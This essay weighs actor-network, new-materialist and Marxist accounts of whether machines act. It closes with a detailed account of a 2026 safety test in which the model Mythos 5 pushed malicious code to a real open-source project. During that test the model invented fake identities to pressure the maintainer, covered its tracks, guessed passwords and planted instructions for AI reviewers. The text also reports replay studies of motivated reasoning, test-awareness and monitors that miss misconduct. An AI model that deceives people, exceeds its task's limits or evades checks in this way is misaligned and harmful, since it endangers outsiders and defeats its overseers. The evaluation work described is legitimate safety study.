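Drivers can also find a way round a speed bump, but Latour's followers seldom dwell on that. Söderberg and Netzén conclude that actor-network theorists tend to disregard the solidity of things when the subject is class or race. Winner's example may not be the best support for their argument, since New York's rules already kept buses off the parkways. But a sociologist who doubts his history still has to explain why the effects of a concrete speed bump are fixed while those of a concrete bridge are open to interpretation.

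In 1983 Latour had given another answer, that researchers can keep following a network outwards until it takes in everything that others call capitalism or the state. Söderberg and Netzén grant that this is possible in theory but think it would be very laborious. They say that after three decades of such research there was still little work on military technology or workplace machinery. They also notice that studies meant to treat people and things alike nearly always centre on a human who puts the network together. In Callon's study, for example, the biologists recruited the larvae, and nobody has written an account with those roles reversed.

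The political scientist Daniel McCarthy seems to make the opposite complaint in *Objects in Motion*, that Latour's idea of power is too static because it lacks a sense of history as a process. He recommends Marx's concept of dead labour as a way to study objects without losing sight of private property and the state. The two complaints are compatible, just as a series of photographs of a busy street can show a different crowd each time without showing anyone moving. To understand the street, one would have to know who lives there, who owns the shops and how long the leases run.

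The same could happen in a study of AI. A company may replace its model every few months while the ownership of the data centres hardly changes. A researcher could accurately describe what each model did and never mention the owners. This objection would be just as strong if the models were agents in the fullest sense.

### Who speaks for the scallops?

The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley raised a problem about evidence in their 1992 essay *Epistemological Chicken*. The title refers to the game in which children dare one another to run across the road in front of a car. Collins and Yearley thought that sociologists of science were playing a similar game, in which each new school dared to doubt more than the last, and that Callon and Latour had gone too far.

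They asked how Callon knew what the larvae had done. If he accepted what the marine biologists told him, he was repeating a scientific account that they could give better themselves, and he had stopped asking how they came to believe it. If he treated their reports as claims that needed explaining, his study was about people, and the larvae appeared in it only as something people talked about. Either way, he had discovered nothing about larvae as actors, which would have required him to become an expert on scallops.

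Callon and Latour replied in the same volume. They said that their critics could picture only a single line with nature at one end and society at the other, so giving any credit to things looked like surrendering to scientists. Callon and Latour wanted to explain how people come to divide the world into nature and society. While the biologists were still arguing about what the larvae could do, a sociologist had no finished account to borrow, but he could watch the scientists, nets and larvae.

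This is a reasonable defence of studying science while it is unsettled, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Callon's statement that no larvae attached to the collectors still depends on somebody who knew how to look for them. However, Collins and Yearley prove less than they suppose, because relying on experts limits what a sociologist can claim to know about a thing, not what the thing can do. Historians know what most of Napoleon's soldiers did only from other people's reports, and nobody infers from this that the soldiers did nothing.

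AI makes the problem both easier and harder. An agent's software can log every command, a better record than anyone had of the larvae. But the log doesn't show why the agent chose those commands, and the people best placed to find out often work for the company that sells the model. The biologists had an interest in their scallops, but not a comparable one. A model will also explain its own behaviour if asked, as no larva could, but researchers can't assume the explanation is correct.

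### A thing that plans

Hornborg, Lindstrøm and Malm mostly had stones, guns and coal in mind. Lindstrøm does mention computers, and says that they do nothing by themselves because people have programmed everything in advance. That is a fair description of a heart pacemaker, another of her examples, but not of a trained model, whose steps nobody wrote in advance. Her remark about the gunman doesn't apply to an AI agent either, because an agent whose task is to obtain a file can choose which computer to break into, while a gun cannot choose another man.

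She has a better test, which she takes from the psychologist Albert Bandura and proposes to use on animals. Bandura lists four features of human agency. Lindstrøm doesn't apply them to machines, but it is easy to see how one might, for example with an AI agent that has to repair a faulty program:

- *Intentionality* means having plans and strategies. The agent writes a plan before it changes anything.
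- *Forethought* means representing likely results. It predicts that a change in one file will cause an error in another.
- *Self-reactiveness* means adjusting along the way. When a test fails, it tries something else.
- *Self-reflectiveness* means evaluating one's own plans and results. It reviews its work and may decide that the whole approach was wrong.

Today's AI agents do something that looks like each of these, though not reliably. Lindstrøm would still exclude them, because she holds that only living things with a nervous system can act. She counts cockatoos as agents, partly because of experiments on how they solve problems in several steps. Her two standards lead to the same conclusion about cockatoos, and about stones, but to different conclusions about AI. She could say that a bird's behaviour is good evidence of motives because its brain is related to ours, whereas a model trained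 on human writing might produce the signs of a motive without having one. That is a strong reason for caution about what a model wants or feels, but a weaker reason to deny that it plans, since a plan that repairs the program has worked whether or not the model felt anything.

Hornborg faces the same choice. He describes agency as the capacity to choose a response, but he also ties it to sentience, the capacity to feel. A dog has both capacities and a stone has neither, so he never had to say which one matters. An AI agent can respond to an obstacle in several ways, but nobody knows how to establish whether it feels anything. If agency requires feeling, a machine's ability to plan cannot show that it has agency. Hornborg would need to explain why choosing requires feeling. He might say that nothing matters to a being that cannot feel, so it can only pursue goals on somebody else's behalf.

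Malm's argument is weakened more, because he assumed that anyone who extends agency beyond human beings must also extend it to coal. An obvious alternative is to extend it only to things that can plan, which excludes coal. But his political worry becomes more serious. No oil company could persuade a court that the oil had decided to burn, whereas a company whose AI agent has caused damage can say that the agent chose to do it, and the logs may support that claim.

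## Could a machine count as an agent on Marxist terms?

New materialists suspect that Marxists would deny that a machine has agency, however well it planned. The political theorist Samantha Frost, whom Choat quotes, says that for Marxists the agency of matter is always "derivative of deliberate human agency". On this reading, a thing acts only because people have given it some power, and its actions matter only because they affect people. If she is right, nothing an AI model did could count against the Marxist view, because Marxists would trace every step back to whoever built, trained or paid for the model.

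In *We Have Never Been Modern*, Latour accuses Marxists of treating gods and commodities as mere projections of social relations while treating economic forces as laws of nature. He later made the same accusation against critics in general. Bennett complains that Marxists picture material forces as limits on what people can do and overlook what matter does by itself. Marx lends these charges some support in the *Grundrisse*, where he looked forward to "the full development of human mastery over the forces of nature".

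Choat concedes that Marx sometimes celebrated mastery, but thinks other passages outweigh these. Marx and Engels wrote that people produce under material conditions that do not depend on their will. People are also part of the nature they work on, and the work changes them. Marxists have avoided basing their materialism on a theory of matter, partly because physicists keep revising theirs, as Einstein revised Newton's. They study how people produce things, and Choat accepts that this is "anthropocentric" only in the sense that it sets out to explain human history. He adds that Bennett's own examples need this kind of study. She says a woodworker is well placed to notice how lively wood is, but that surely depends on whether the woodworker is a medieval artisan, a factory hand or a capitalist with a weekend hobby.

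This is a better reply to Bennett than to Frost. Wood splits along the grain whatever the carpenter wants, so it isn't passive, but splitting along the grain is not a purpose. A Marxist can accept that matter has any number of properties and still hold that every purpose in the workshop came from a person. Whether Marxists have to hold this depends on their reasons for it.

### Capacity and position

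Marxists who deny that machines act sometimes argue that machines lack the capacity, because a machine, like Marx's bee, has no picture of the result it is working towards. At other times they point to the machine's social position: somebody owns it, it earns no wage, and it appears in the accounts as capital.

The argument from capacity depends on facts about machines, which can change. Marx was right that looms had no purposes. If engineers built a machine that had purposes, a Marxist could acknowledge this without giving up anything Marx said about class, property or exploitation.

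The argument from position looks safer, since a machine doesn't stop being property when it gets cleverer. In the *Grundrisse*, Marx describes labour as "not-capital". Tetler (2022), in *'The Real Not-Capital'?*, points out that this idea is missing from *Capital*, though several later authors have used it to read Marx against the orthodox interpretation. If labour is by definition whatever is opposed to capital, a machine that a company owns as capital cannot be labour. But it doesn't follow that the machine cannot act, and Marx's remarks on slavery show why.

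### The speaking tool

An employer who pays wages buys labour a week or a month at a time. A slave owner pays the whole price at the start and recovers it over the slave's working life, as a mill owner does with an engine. In *Capital Volume II*, Marx therefore treats money spent on slaves like money spent on fixed capital. He says the Athenians regarded the gain from a slave as interest on the purchase price plus an allowance for depreciation, and he compares them with people who rent out houses or machinery.

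Xenophon describes such an arrangement, which resembles a modern equipment lease with a maintenance clause. The Athenian general Nicias hired out a thousand slaves to a contractor in the silver mines for an obol (a sixth of a drachma) each per day, and the contractor had to replace any who were lost.

But slaves plainly acted, as Marx recognized. In a footnote to the first volume of *Capital*, he cites a Roman classification in which a plough is a mute tool, an ox a half-mute one and a slave a speaking one. He adds that slaves showed they were neither animals nor implements by eagerly mistreating the animals and damaging the implements. Their owners therefore gave them the heaviest and clumsiest tools, because these were hard to break.

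A Marxist cannot conclude that something is not an agent just because it is fixed capital. That classification describes what the owner paid and how he recovers the money, and leaves open what his purchase can do. Anyone who inferred from a slaveholder's accounts that slaves were passive would mistake a role that property law had forced on people for a fact about their nature, which is the mistake Marx calls fetishism. Likewise, a company may own an AI model and write off its cost over three years, but this doesn't determine whether the model acts.

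The comparison is not evidence that AI models act, or that they resemble slaves in any other way. Slaves were human beings with feelings and purposes, and most people who deny that machines have agency would say that this is the difference. But that is an argument from capacity, so a Marxist who makes it has to examine what the machine can do.

Marxists disagree about whether slaves produce value in Marx's sense. Some hold that only wage labour does. Others point to Marx's account of American cotton plantations, where owners who sold to the world market sometimes used up a slave's life in seven years of labour. If slaves do produce value, a worker can create value even when bought outright, as a machine is. If they don't, a being can plan and work all day without creating any value. Either way, showing that machines create no value would not be enough to show that they do not act.

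### The power to refuse

George Caffentzis defended Marx's claim about machines in *Why Machines Cannot Create Value* in the 1990s, when writers such as Jeremy Rifkin were predicting that computers would soon end most employment. Caffentzis had heard similar forecasts as a student thirty years earlier.

Caffentzis takes computers more seriously than most Marxists had. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that could do any calculation a person can do by following fixed rules. So a machine could in principle do any job that managers can reduce to rules, whether spinning or bookkeeping. Caffentzis infers that no skill can explain why labour creates value and machines do not, because a machine could have any skill a defender of Marx might name. He holds instead that labour creates value because it can refuse to be labour, meaning that workers can refuse to work.

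An employer who hires someone for a day has bought only the possibility of a day's work. Unlike a loom, which can break but cannot bargain for better terms, a worker can slow down, walk out or join a strike, so the employer needs wages, foremen and threats to get the work done.

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and these refusals benefit the company by helping it avoid lawsuits. A model that refuses in this way is more like a bank clerk following a rule against lending to bankrupts than a clerk on strike. To qualify as an agent on Caffentzis's terms, an AI would have to withhold work its owner wanted, for reasons its developers had not trained into it, and its owner would have to take that refusal into account.

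Unlike an employer, the owner can also retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy. If this always works and costs little, the refusal is just a fault to repair, like a jam in a loom. If it works only sometimes, he has to accept what work he can get, as the slave owners did when they handed out heavy tools.

Mules are a problem for Caffentzis because they can refuse to work, yet Marxists don't think they create value. He could answer that refusal has to be something workers can organise and bargain over. That would exclude mules and an AI that merely stopped, but not a group of AI agents that coordinated a stoppage and asked for something in return for resuming work.

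Many value theorists would say that he was wrong to look for a human capacity that explains why machines can't create value. He had gone through the capacities that people have and machines lack, and chosen the only one he could not rule out. The Soviet economist Isaak Rubin had argued in the 1920s that value is a relation between people, who produce separately and find out through exchange how much their work counts. On that view, no capacity makes labour create value, so even a machine that went on strike would create none. This reply protects Marx's claim about machines against any advance in what they can do, but only by making the claim independent of their abilities.

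Caffentzis and orthodox Marxists give the same answer to a more practical objection, that highly automated companies often make large profits. Marx explains these profits in the third volume of *Capital*. Suppose two firms each invest $100, and each dollar of wages brings in a dollar of surplus value.

| | Machines and materials | Wages | Surplus value | Value of product | Price at equal profit |
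|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated firm | $90 | $10 | $10 | $110 | $150 |
| Labour-intensive firm | $10 | $90 | $90 | $190 | $150 |

If prices matched values, the automated firm would earn a 10 per cent profit and the labour-intensive firm 90 per cent. Investors would therefore move their money into the labour-intensive firm until both earned the average of 50 per cent. Each firm would then make $50 on its $100 investment, and $40 of the automated firm's profit would come from the other firm's workers. So an AI company's profits would not show that its models create value.

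According to Non.copyriot's *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, Caffentzis uses this to predict that when one sector comes to rely more on machines, another comes to rely more on labour, and he cites the growth of service jobs since the 1980s. The prediction is useful because it could be proved false. If AI took over service work too, and profits held up with no new labour-intensive sector to supply them, that would be strong evidence against his theory.

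### General AI as labour-power

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff start from similar premises but reach a different conclusion. They treat AI as a kind of machine that Marx could not have anticipated. They think left-wing authors who stress how many hidden workers AI still needs understate what the technology can do, and they also criticise those who expect automation to deliver communism. They think AI is becoming infrastructure, a "means of cognition" that will be as widely available to business as electricity.

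They agree that AI is, for now, fixed capital. Their more radical claim concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could switch between kinds of tasks as people do. Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020) calls AGI a largely fictional realm and reports their count of 45 AGI projects worldwide. Language models have since taken on so many kinds of work that the question is much less hypothetical.

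Marx defines labour-power as the mental and physical capabilities that a person uses whenever she produces something useful. It is general, since a spinner who loses her job can learn to bake. An ordinary machine lacks this general capacity, so a spinning machine can only spin. An AGI could learn to bake, or at least to manage a bakery. Non.copyriot reports an argument that if machines acquired the powers of perception and thought that people have so far monopolised, fixed capital would turn into variable capital and could generate surplus value independently.

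Marx's definition also mentions a living human being, which seems to rule machines out. These writers regard that restriction as a prejudice in need of an argument. Khreiche says that they challenge Marx's humanist assumptions with recent work on animals and with the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which they take to show that creativity isn't distinctly human. They even consider that capital might one day run without people, who would then be outdated hardware.

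The best case for their view comes from Marx's explanation of profit. An employer profits because the cost of keeping a worker going for a day does not depend on how much she produces that day. The same is true of an AGI, whose electricity and chips might cost $50 a day while its work sold for $200.

But generality alone would not make an AGI a wage worker. In *Capital*, Marx says that workers must own their labour-power and sell it for a limited time, because someone who sold it once and for all would become a slave. They must also have nothing else to live on. An AGI that a company rents out meets neither condition. The company sells the AGI's services and keeps the money, much as Nicias did with his miners. To become variable capital in the full sense, the AGI would need a legal right to sell its own work and a need that forced it to sell, such as having to pay for its own electricity.

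Competition is another problem. If any firm can run one more copy of the AGI for $50 a day, firms will keep adding copies until the work sells for little more than $50 and the $150 gap disappears. Employers cannot add human workers this way. A company that keeps its model to itself may preserve the gap, but a Marxist would call that income monopoly rent.

Orthodox theorists disagree about why human labour is special. Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, maintains that human labour alone is the ultimate cause of profit, and explains this by the causal powers of human beings. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a reply in the same magazine, objects that this badly misrepresents Marx. An account based on causal powers is open to the argument of *Inhuman Power* that if people create value because of something they can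 do, a machine that could do the same would also create value. An account like Rubin's avoids that result, but an orthodox theorist who accepts Rubin's account can no longer cite a machine's failure to create value as evidence about its abilities.

Singling out labour also faces a mathematical objection. In the early 1980s the economist John Roemer showed that whenever an economy makes profits, labour is "exploited" in the sense that the goods a worker can buy with an hour's wage take less than an hour of labour to produce. He then showed that the same holds for any product that all industries need, directly or indirectly. For example, making a ton of steel uses up less than a ton of steel, even counting the steel in the machines and in the fuel supply. One could therefore write a theory of value in which steel is the source of all profit, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer labour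 to steel or to hours of computing.

Cockshott and Renaud (2016) answer empirically, comparing labour with other possible sources of value and concluding that labour fits prices best. They also argue that differences between people and horses explain why machines could replace horses, and that human labour remains important despite robots.

This is the right kind of evidence for choosing between labour and steel, but it creates a difficulty for Caffentzis. If profits equalise as in the table, the automated firm's price is well above the labour value of its goods, so prices in automated industries should match labour values poorly. The evidence also comes from economies in which people did nearly all the planning and deciding, so we cannot infer from it what prices would follow if AI agents did a large part of that work.

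### Surplus from connections

Jernej Markelj and Claudio Celis Bueno reject Marx's division between labour and capital, rather than asking whether a machine could join the human side of it. In a 2023 article on data and labour, they took up two ideas from Deleuze and Guattari, machinic agency and machinic surplus value. They use these ideas to argue against the linguist Emily Bender in *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models* (Celis Bueno and Markelj, 2024).

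Bender and her colleagues call language models "stochastic parrots" because they produce likely sequences of words without understanding what the words mean. For Bender, meaning links the form of an utterance to what a speaker intends to communicate about the world, and a system trained only on text has access only to the form. People readily imagine a mind behind fluent text, and she fears that getting used to treating machines as people will make it easier for them to treat one another as machines.

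Celis Bueno and Markelj reply that her argument assumes speakers have thoughts first and then put them into words. They follow the philosophers Jacques Derrida and Bernard Stiegler, who held that writing and other technologies helped form human thought. They also cite the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, who objects that the parrot comparison treats human cognition as the only kind that counts, even though parrots have minds of a sort.

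This argument is only partly convincing. Writing may well have shaped how people think, but Bender asks whether a model can mean something by a sentence, as a person who learned to think with the help of books can. Explaining how people acquired this ability doesn't show that a model has it.

In their own proposal, they locate machinic agency in the connections between people and things, which doesn't require the model to mean anything. A language model works through developers, moderators, users, training data, servers, cables, electricity and cooling water, and each of these changes what the others can do. They say they are not crediting AI with consciousness. They think people who expect a superhuman AI to break free are still using a human model of agency and applying it to the machine.

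In 1972 Deleuze and Guattari distinguished the human surplus value of variable capital from a machinic surplus value of constant capital. Celis Bueno and Markelj explain machinic surplus value as "amplification by connection", a gain that arises when parts work together and that a company can capture if it controls the connections. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and correct its mistakes, and the company trains the next version on their corrections. The new version attracts more users, who correct it further. No one user or engineer produced the improvement, and most of the users never thought of themselves as working. Celis Bueno and Markelj conclude that Marx's concept of surplus value, which covers only deliberate human effort, leaves out much of what such companies exploit.

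An AI could easily qualify as an agent here. It only has to be connected to people and things in a way that alters what they can do, and it doesn't need purposes or the power to refuse. But its agency is a share of the agency that belongs to the whole arrangement. The cooling water also has a share, so the concept doesn't help determine whether a model that plans differs from a pump.

An orthodox Marxist could point out that Marx already had a theory of gains from connection. His chapter on cooperation in *Capital* observes that a dozen people can lift a weight that none of them could move alone. The employer pays each worker separately and pays nothing extra for their combined power. Marx explains this gain without a second kind of surplus value, since working together makes labour more productive and cheapens the goods that workers live on. The chatbot's users are harder to fit into this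 account because nobody employs them. An orthodox theorist might compare their corrections to wild timber, which requires no labour except collecting it, and call the company's extra profit rent.

Labour time can also be measured in hours, even if people dispute how many went into a yard of cloth. Celis Bueno and Markelj suggest no way to measure amplification, so it is hard to say when a company has captured more of it. Their idea does draw attention to people whose unpaid activity improves a product, and researchers could study that activity without deciding what to call the gain.

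In *Vectoral Agents*, Markelj and Celis Bueno (2025) argue that institutions still assign wages, profit and authorship as if results came from individuals' deliberate efforts. Social media platforms likewise address users as though they controlled their feeds, but what users see depends on their own past clicks, other people's data, algorithms and content moderators. Markelj and Celis Bueno regard this way of assigning credit as a form of power in its own right. If they are right, the fact that an AI model earns no wage mainly shows whom employers and courts recognise as a worker, since it is possible to work without a wage, as slaves did in the Athenian silver mines.

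## What happened when an AI model under test attacked a real software project?

Many arguments about machines that plan concern systems nobody has built, but there are logs of what Mythos 5 did. In October 2026, its developer, Anthropic, and AISI, which had been testing it, each published a study of its conduct between 25 and 28 July.

### The task and the settings

AISI wanted to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to its *Incident Report*, published that August, testers ran seven models on them 122 times, including 43 runs of Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each run, the model worked unsupervised through the steps of a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

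The testers left internet access on, partly so that the models could download tools and partly to measure what a capable attacker could do. Mythos 5 therefore didn't have to break out of anything to go online. The testers also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses. Both choices were common in such tests, though neither matches how the companies offer their models to the public.

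Some of the instructions mistakenly put off limits a network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 received such instructions in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of them. The mistake explains only part of what happened, since AISI also found unsanctioned conduct in runs where the model had what it needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the model to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI says it had not been clear that models needed to be told this after alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend.

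### What the model did

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a website where programmers publish and review code. It searched there for a likely project and chose one whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It opened an account, proposed a change that contained malicious code, and wrote to the maintainer to urge approval. It also invented more identities to add pressure.

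An outside developer warned that the code was malicious. The model posted reassurances, called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct it while trying to put the malicious code back. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer never approved the change. According to XenoSpectrum, the model kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could use in one run.

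AISI counted 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in ten runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, most of them during the attempt on the software project. Anthropic's researchers also reviewed the other eight Mythos 5 runs and found that the model had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six and had tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers in five. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

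AISI found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. People prevented worse effects when the maintainer refused the code and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided. Anthropic writes that the actions affected real people and organisations. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because a maintainer who has to deal with invented correspondents loses time even if the attack fails.

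Nobody was watching the run live. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

### The replays

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if the testers had made them up. If the model had merely been mistaken, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested this by replaying the situation.

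A long run can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that wrongly described people as simulated. They then added up to sixteen clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The model could then continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the replies of websites and people, so nothing reached the outside world.

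The researchers varied the number of clarifications from none to sixteen in steps of two and ran each version 25 times, for a total of 225 replays per model. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not lower its attack rate. Even with all sixteen clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers counted preparing a further attack as continuing.

The researchers also gave the model the same edited summaries and asked it questions instead of letting it continue. With about four clarifications, it began to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. The clarifications changed its answers but not what it did when it resumed work.

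A direct order had far more effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the sixteen clarifications, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 replays out of 25. They find even three attacks worrying, though they note that testers would usually put such an order in the original instructions, not in a summary. The drop from 25 to 3 also rules out the possibility that the main result occurred because the model ignored edits to its summary.

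Järviniemi and colleagues then examined the reasons models gave for saying the maintainer was simulated, and classed 15 types as clearly invalid. Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model only that June. It also argued that the maintainer could not be a real person, because no responsible tester would let it attack a stranger.

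Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so poor reasoning ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they lacked detailed information about the training and describe their evidence as indirect. People who reason this way usually want something to be true, but the replays can't show whether anything comparable lay behind the model's answers.

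Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but three other Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked.

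### Did newer models behave better?

The replays all began from one incident, so the researchers also generated 100 new simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave a model a hacking challenge with a stated target and a record of failed attempts. The researchers ran each scenario two to five times per model and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
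|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

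Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 did so in only one run. The rate rose across OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to almost a third of runs for GPT-6 Astra. A low rate isn't always reassuring. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but according to its written reasoning, this was mostly because the attack looked difficult. Opus 4.8 usually reached its text limit before the run was over, so its true rate may be higher.

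All these scenarios were simulated, and a model that recognised this could attack without expecting to harm anyone. This is a serious problem for the figure for GPT-6 Astra, which wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it received were fabricated. Mythos 5 wrote this in less than 10 per cent of its runs, and it described the online services as real more often than as simulated.

AISI and Anthropic explain the improvement differently. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues think the later models may simply have recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment in only 2 per cent of runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. If the later models behaved better because they recognised the test, their behaviour in it is a poor guide to how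 they would behave elsewhere.

A separate Anthropic test found a much smaller difference between two of the models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* gives the rate of severely harmful actions in simulation as about 80 per cent for Mythos 5 and 30 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The two tests measured different things, so both sets of figures can be right, but neither measures how often these models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic cautioned that its test does not predict real-world behaviour.

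### In what sense did Mythos 5 go against its developers?

AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits people have given it. Mythos 5 failed by that standard, but it never abandoned its task, since the attack was a way to get the data. Its choice of means went against the wishes of both AISI and Anthropic.

The model broke a written rule when it attacked the forbidden network. The software project's maintainer was not on the list of forbidden targets, so in that case the model violated an expectation that the testers had not written down.

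In August AISI called the evidence about what the model took to be real mixed. The October replays made a simple misunderstanding less likely, but it remains unclear what the model believed during the original run. Other incidents are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' real systems after testers had wrongly told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. It is also unknown how far the AISI results apply outside hacking challenges. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review.

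Much of the evidence also comes from the model's own answers and its written reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do. Nobody can check whether this text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Even if it does, monitoring it might not have revealed a problem. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from an earlier Mythos 5 incident, that an automated monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made it look justified.

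## How would each framework describe the incident?

The main works of all three traditions are older than AI agents, so how each tradition would describe Mythos 5 mostly has to be reconstructed. Two published works are more directly relevant. Venturini (2023) applied Latour's ideas to chatbots, and *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) used actor-network theory to argue that criminologists should study rule-breaking among AI agents. Both appeared before the incident, so applying their arguments to it still means extending them.

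### The company, the skill and the stranger

A Marxist would probably start by rewriting the sentence "the model attacked the project". They might write that a company trained a model to break into computers because businesses pay for that skill, that a government institute ran the model without its usual filters to find out how dangerous it was, and that a programmer who worked for neither had to deal with the result. None of the sources describes the incident this way, but public documents support much of this account.

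Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model in the series describes how the company sells the skill. Anthropic offers one model under two names. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has safeguards that block certain biology and hacking tasks. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Its abilities also power Claude Security, a product for enterprise customers. Anthropic released earlier models of this class in two forms as well.

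A business that wants to find the security flaws in its software before a criminal does needs much the same knowledge as the criminal, so Anthropic can hardly sell the defensive skill without building a good part of the offensive one. If it left the skill out, it would risk losing customers to rivals that have it. Marx's account of competition explains how a company can come to build offensive skill without anyone there wishing harm on strangers.

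The skill draws on other people's work. Venturini points out that programmers who gave advice on the website Stack Overflow did not do so to feed AI, and that companies used such material without paying for it. Mythos 5's use of invented people to pressure a maintainer also had a human precedent. In 2024 an engineer found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, which investigators suspect were fake, complained to the maintainer about delays. Programmers discussed the case widely online, so Mythos 5 very likely learnt from it, although outsiders can't check. If so, the attack recombined the methods of at least one fraudster with the work of many honest programmers.

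Marxists can also suggest why the model went so far. Customers pay for finished tasks, so a company that competes for them has a motive to reward finishing. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model's training rewarded finishing tasks at the expense of sound reasoning. This is the best causal claim a Marxist can make about the incident, but the evidence about the training is indirect, and nobody has shown that commercial pressure shaped it.

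On this account, "against its developers" means against the owner's interests, and the attack was only partly that. It was bad for Anthropic, which cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But the company also sells persistence at hard tasks. The model didn't rebel in Caffentzis's sense either, since it withheld no work and carried on until it ran out of text. Opus 5 came closer to refusing when it wrote, in one of AISI's simulated scenarios, that an attack on an outside project was "not something I will do", but its owner wanted it to decline.

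Ownership is a poor explanation for the attack because Anthropic also owned the better-behaved models. Mythos 5 attacked in more than half of AISI's simulated runs and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever did, and ownership cannot explain that difference because both models had the same owner. A loss of hacking skill doesn't explain it either, since Anthropic reports that the 5.1 models matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal hacking tests. The attack rate also rose from one OpenAI model to the next, although OpenAI and Anthropic sell to similar customers.

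A defender might reply that the owner's interests changed once the incidents became public, because a reckless agent was then bad for business, and that the company therefore trained the recklessness out. But Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, five weeks after AISI stopped the runs, which leaves little time for this. Also, if the pursuit of profit explains recklessness in one model and caution in the next, it would have explained any result AISI could have found, so those results can't test the explanation.

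Ownership more plausibly explains why such incidents happen at all. Järviniemi and colleagues mention other incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, all large companies that compete with one another. Choat made a similar argument about the 2003 blackout. AISI's figures cannot be used to test the ownership explanation, because all eight models in its comparison came from two private companies. A fair test would need an equally skilled model from a public laboratory or a cooperative.

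Ownership explains why outsiders can't settle what made the newer models behave better. AISI's researchers say they would need detailed information about the training, and Anthropic owns that information. They could read unredacted transcripts only on terms the two organisations had agreed. In *Capital*, Marx relied heavily on the reports of English factory inspectors, who had a legal right to enter the mills. A Marxist remedy might begin with a similar right to inspect training records and extend to public control over which skills companies build and sell.

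### Everything that made a difference

Latour's followers would begin with a list of actors, and the published reports mention a good many:

- Mythos 5, which chose the steps;
- AISI's instructions, which in some runs wrongly put the intended route off limits;
- the internet connection, which the testers had left on, and the filters, which they had switched off;
- the summary that replaced the model's record whenever it grew too long;
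- GitHub's sign-up checks, which the model evaded with proxy services and Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from;
- a file in the software project with instructions for an AI coding assistant;
- the invented identities;
- the maintainer, and the outside developer who warned about the code;
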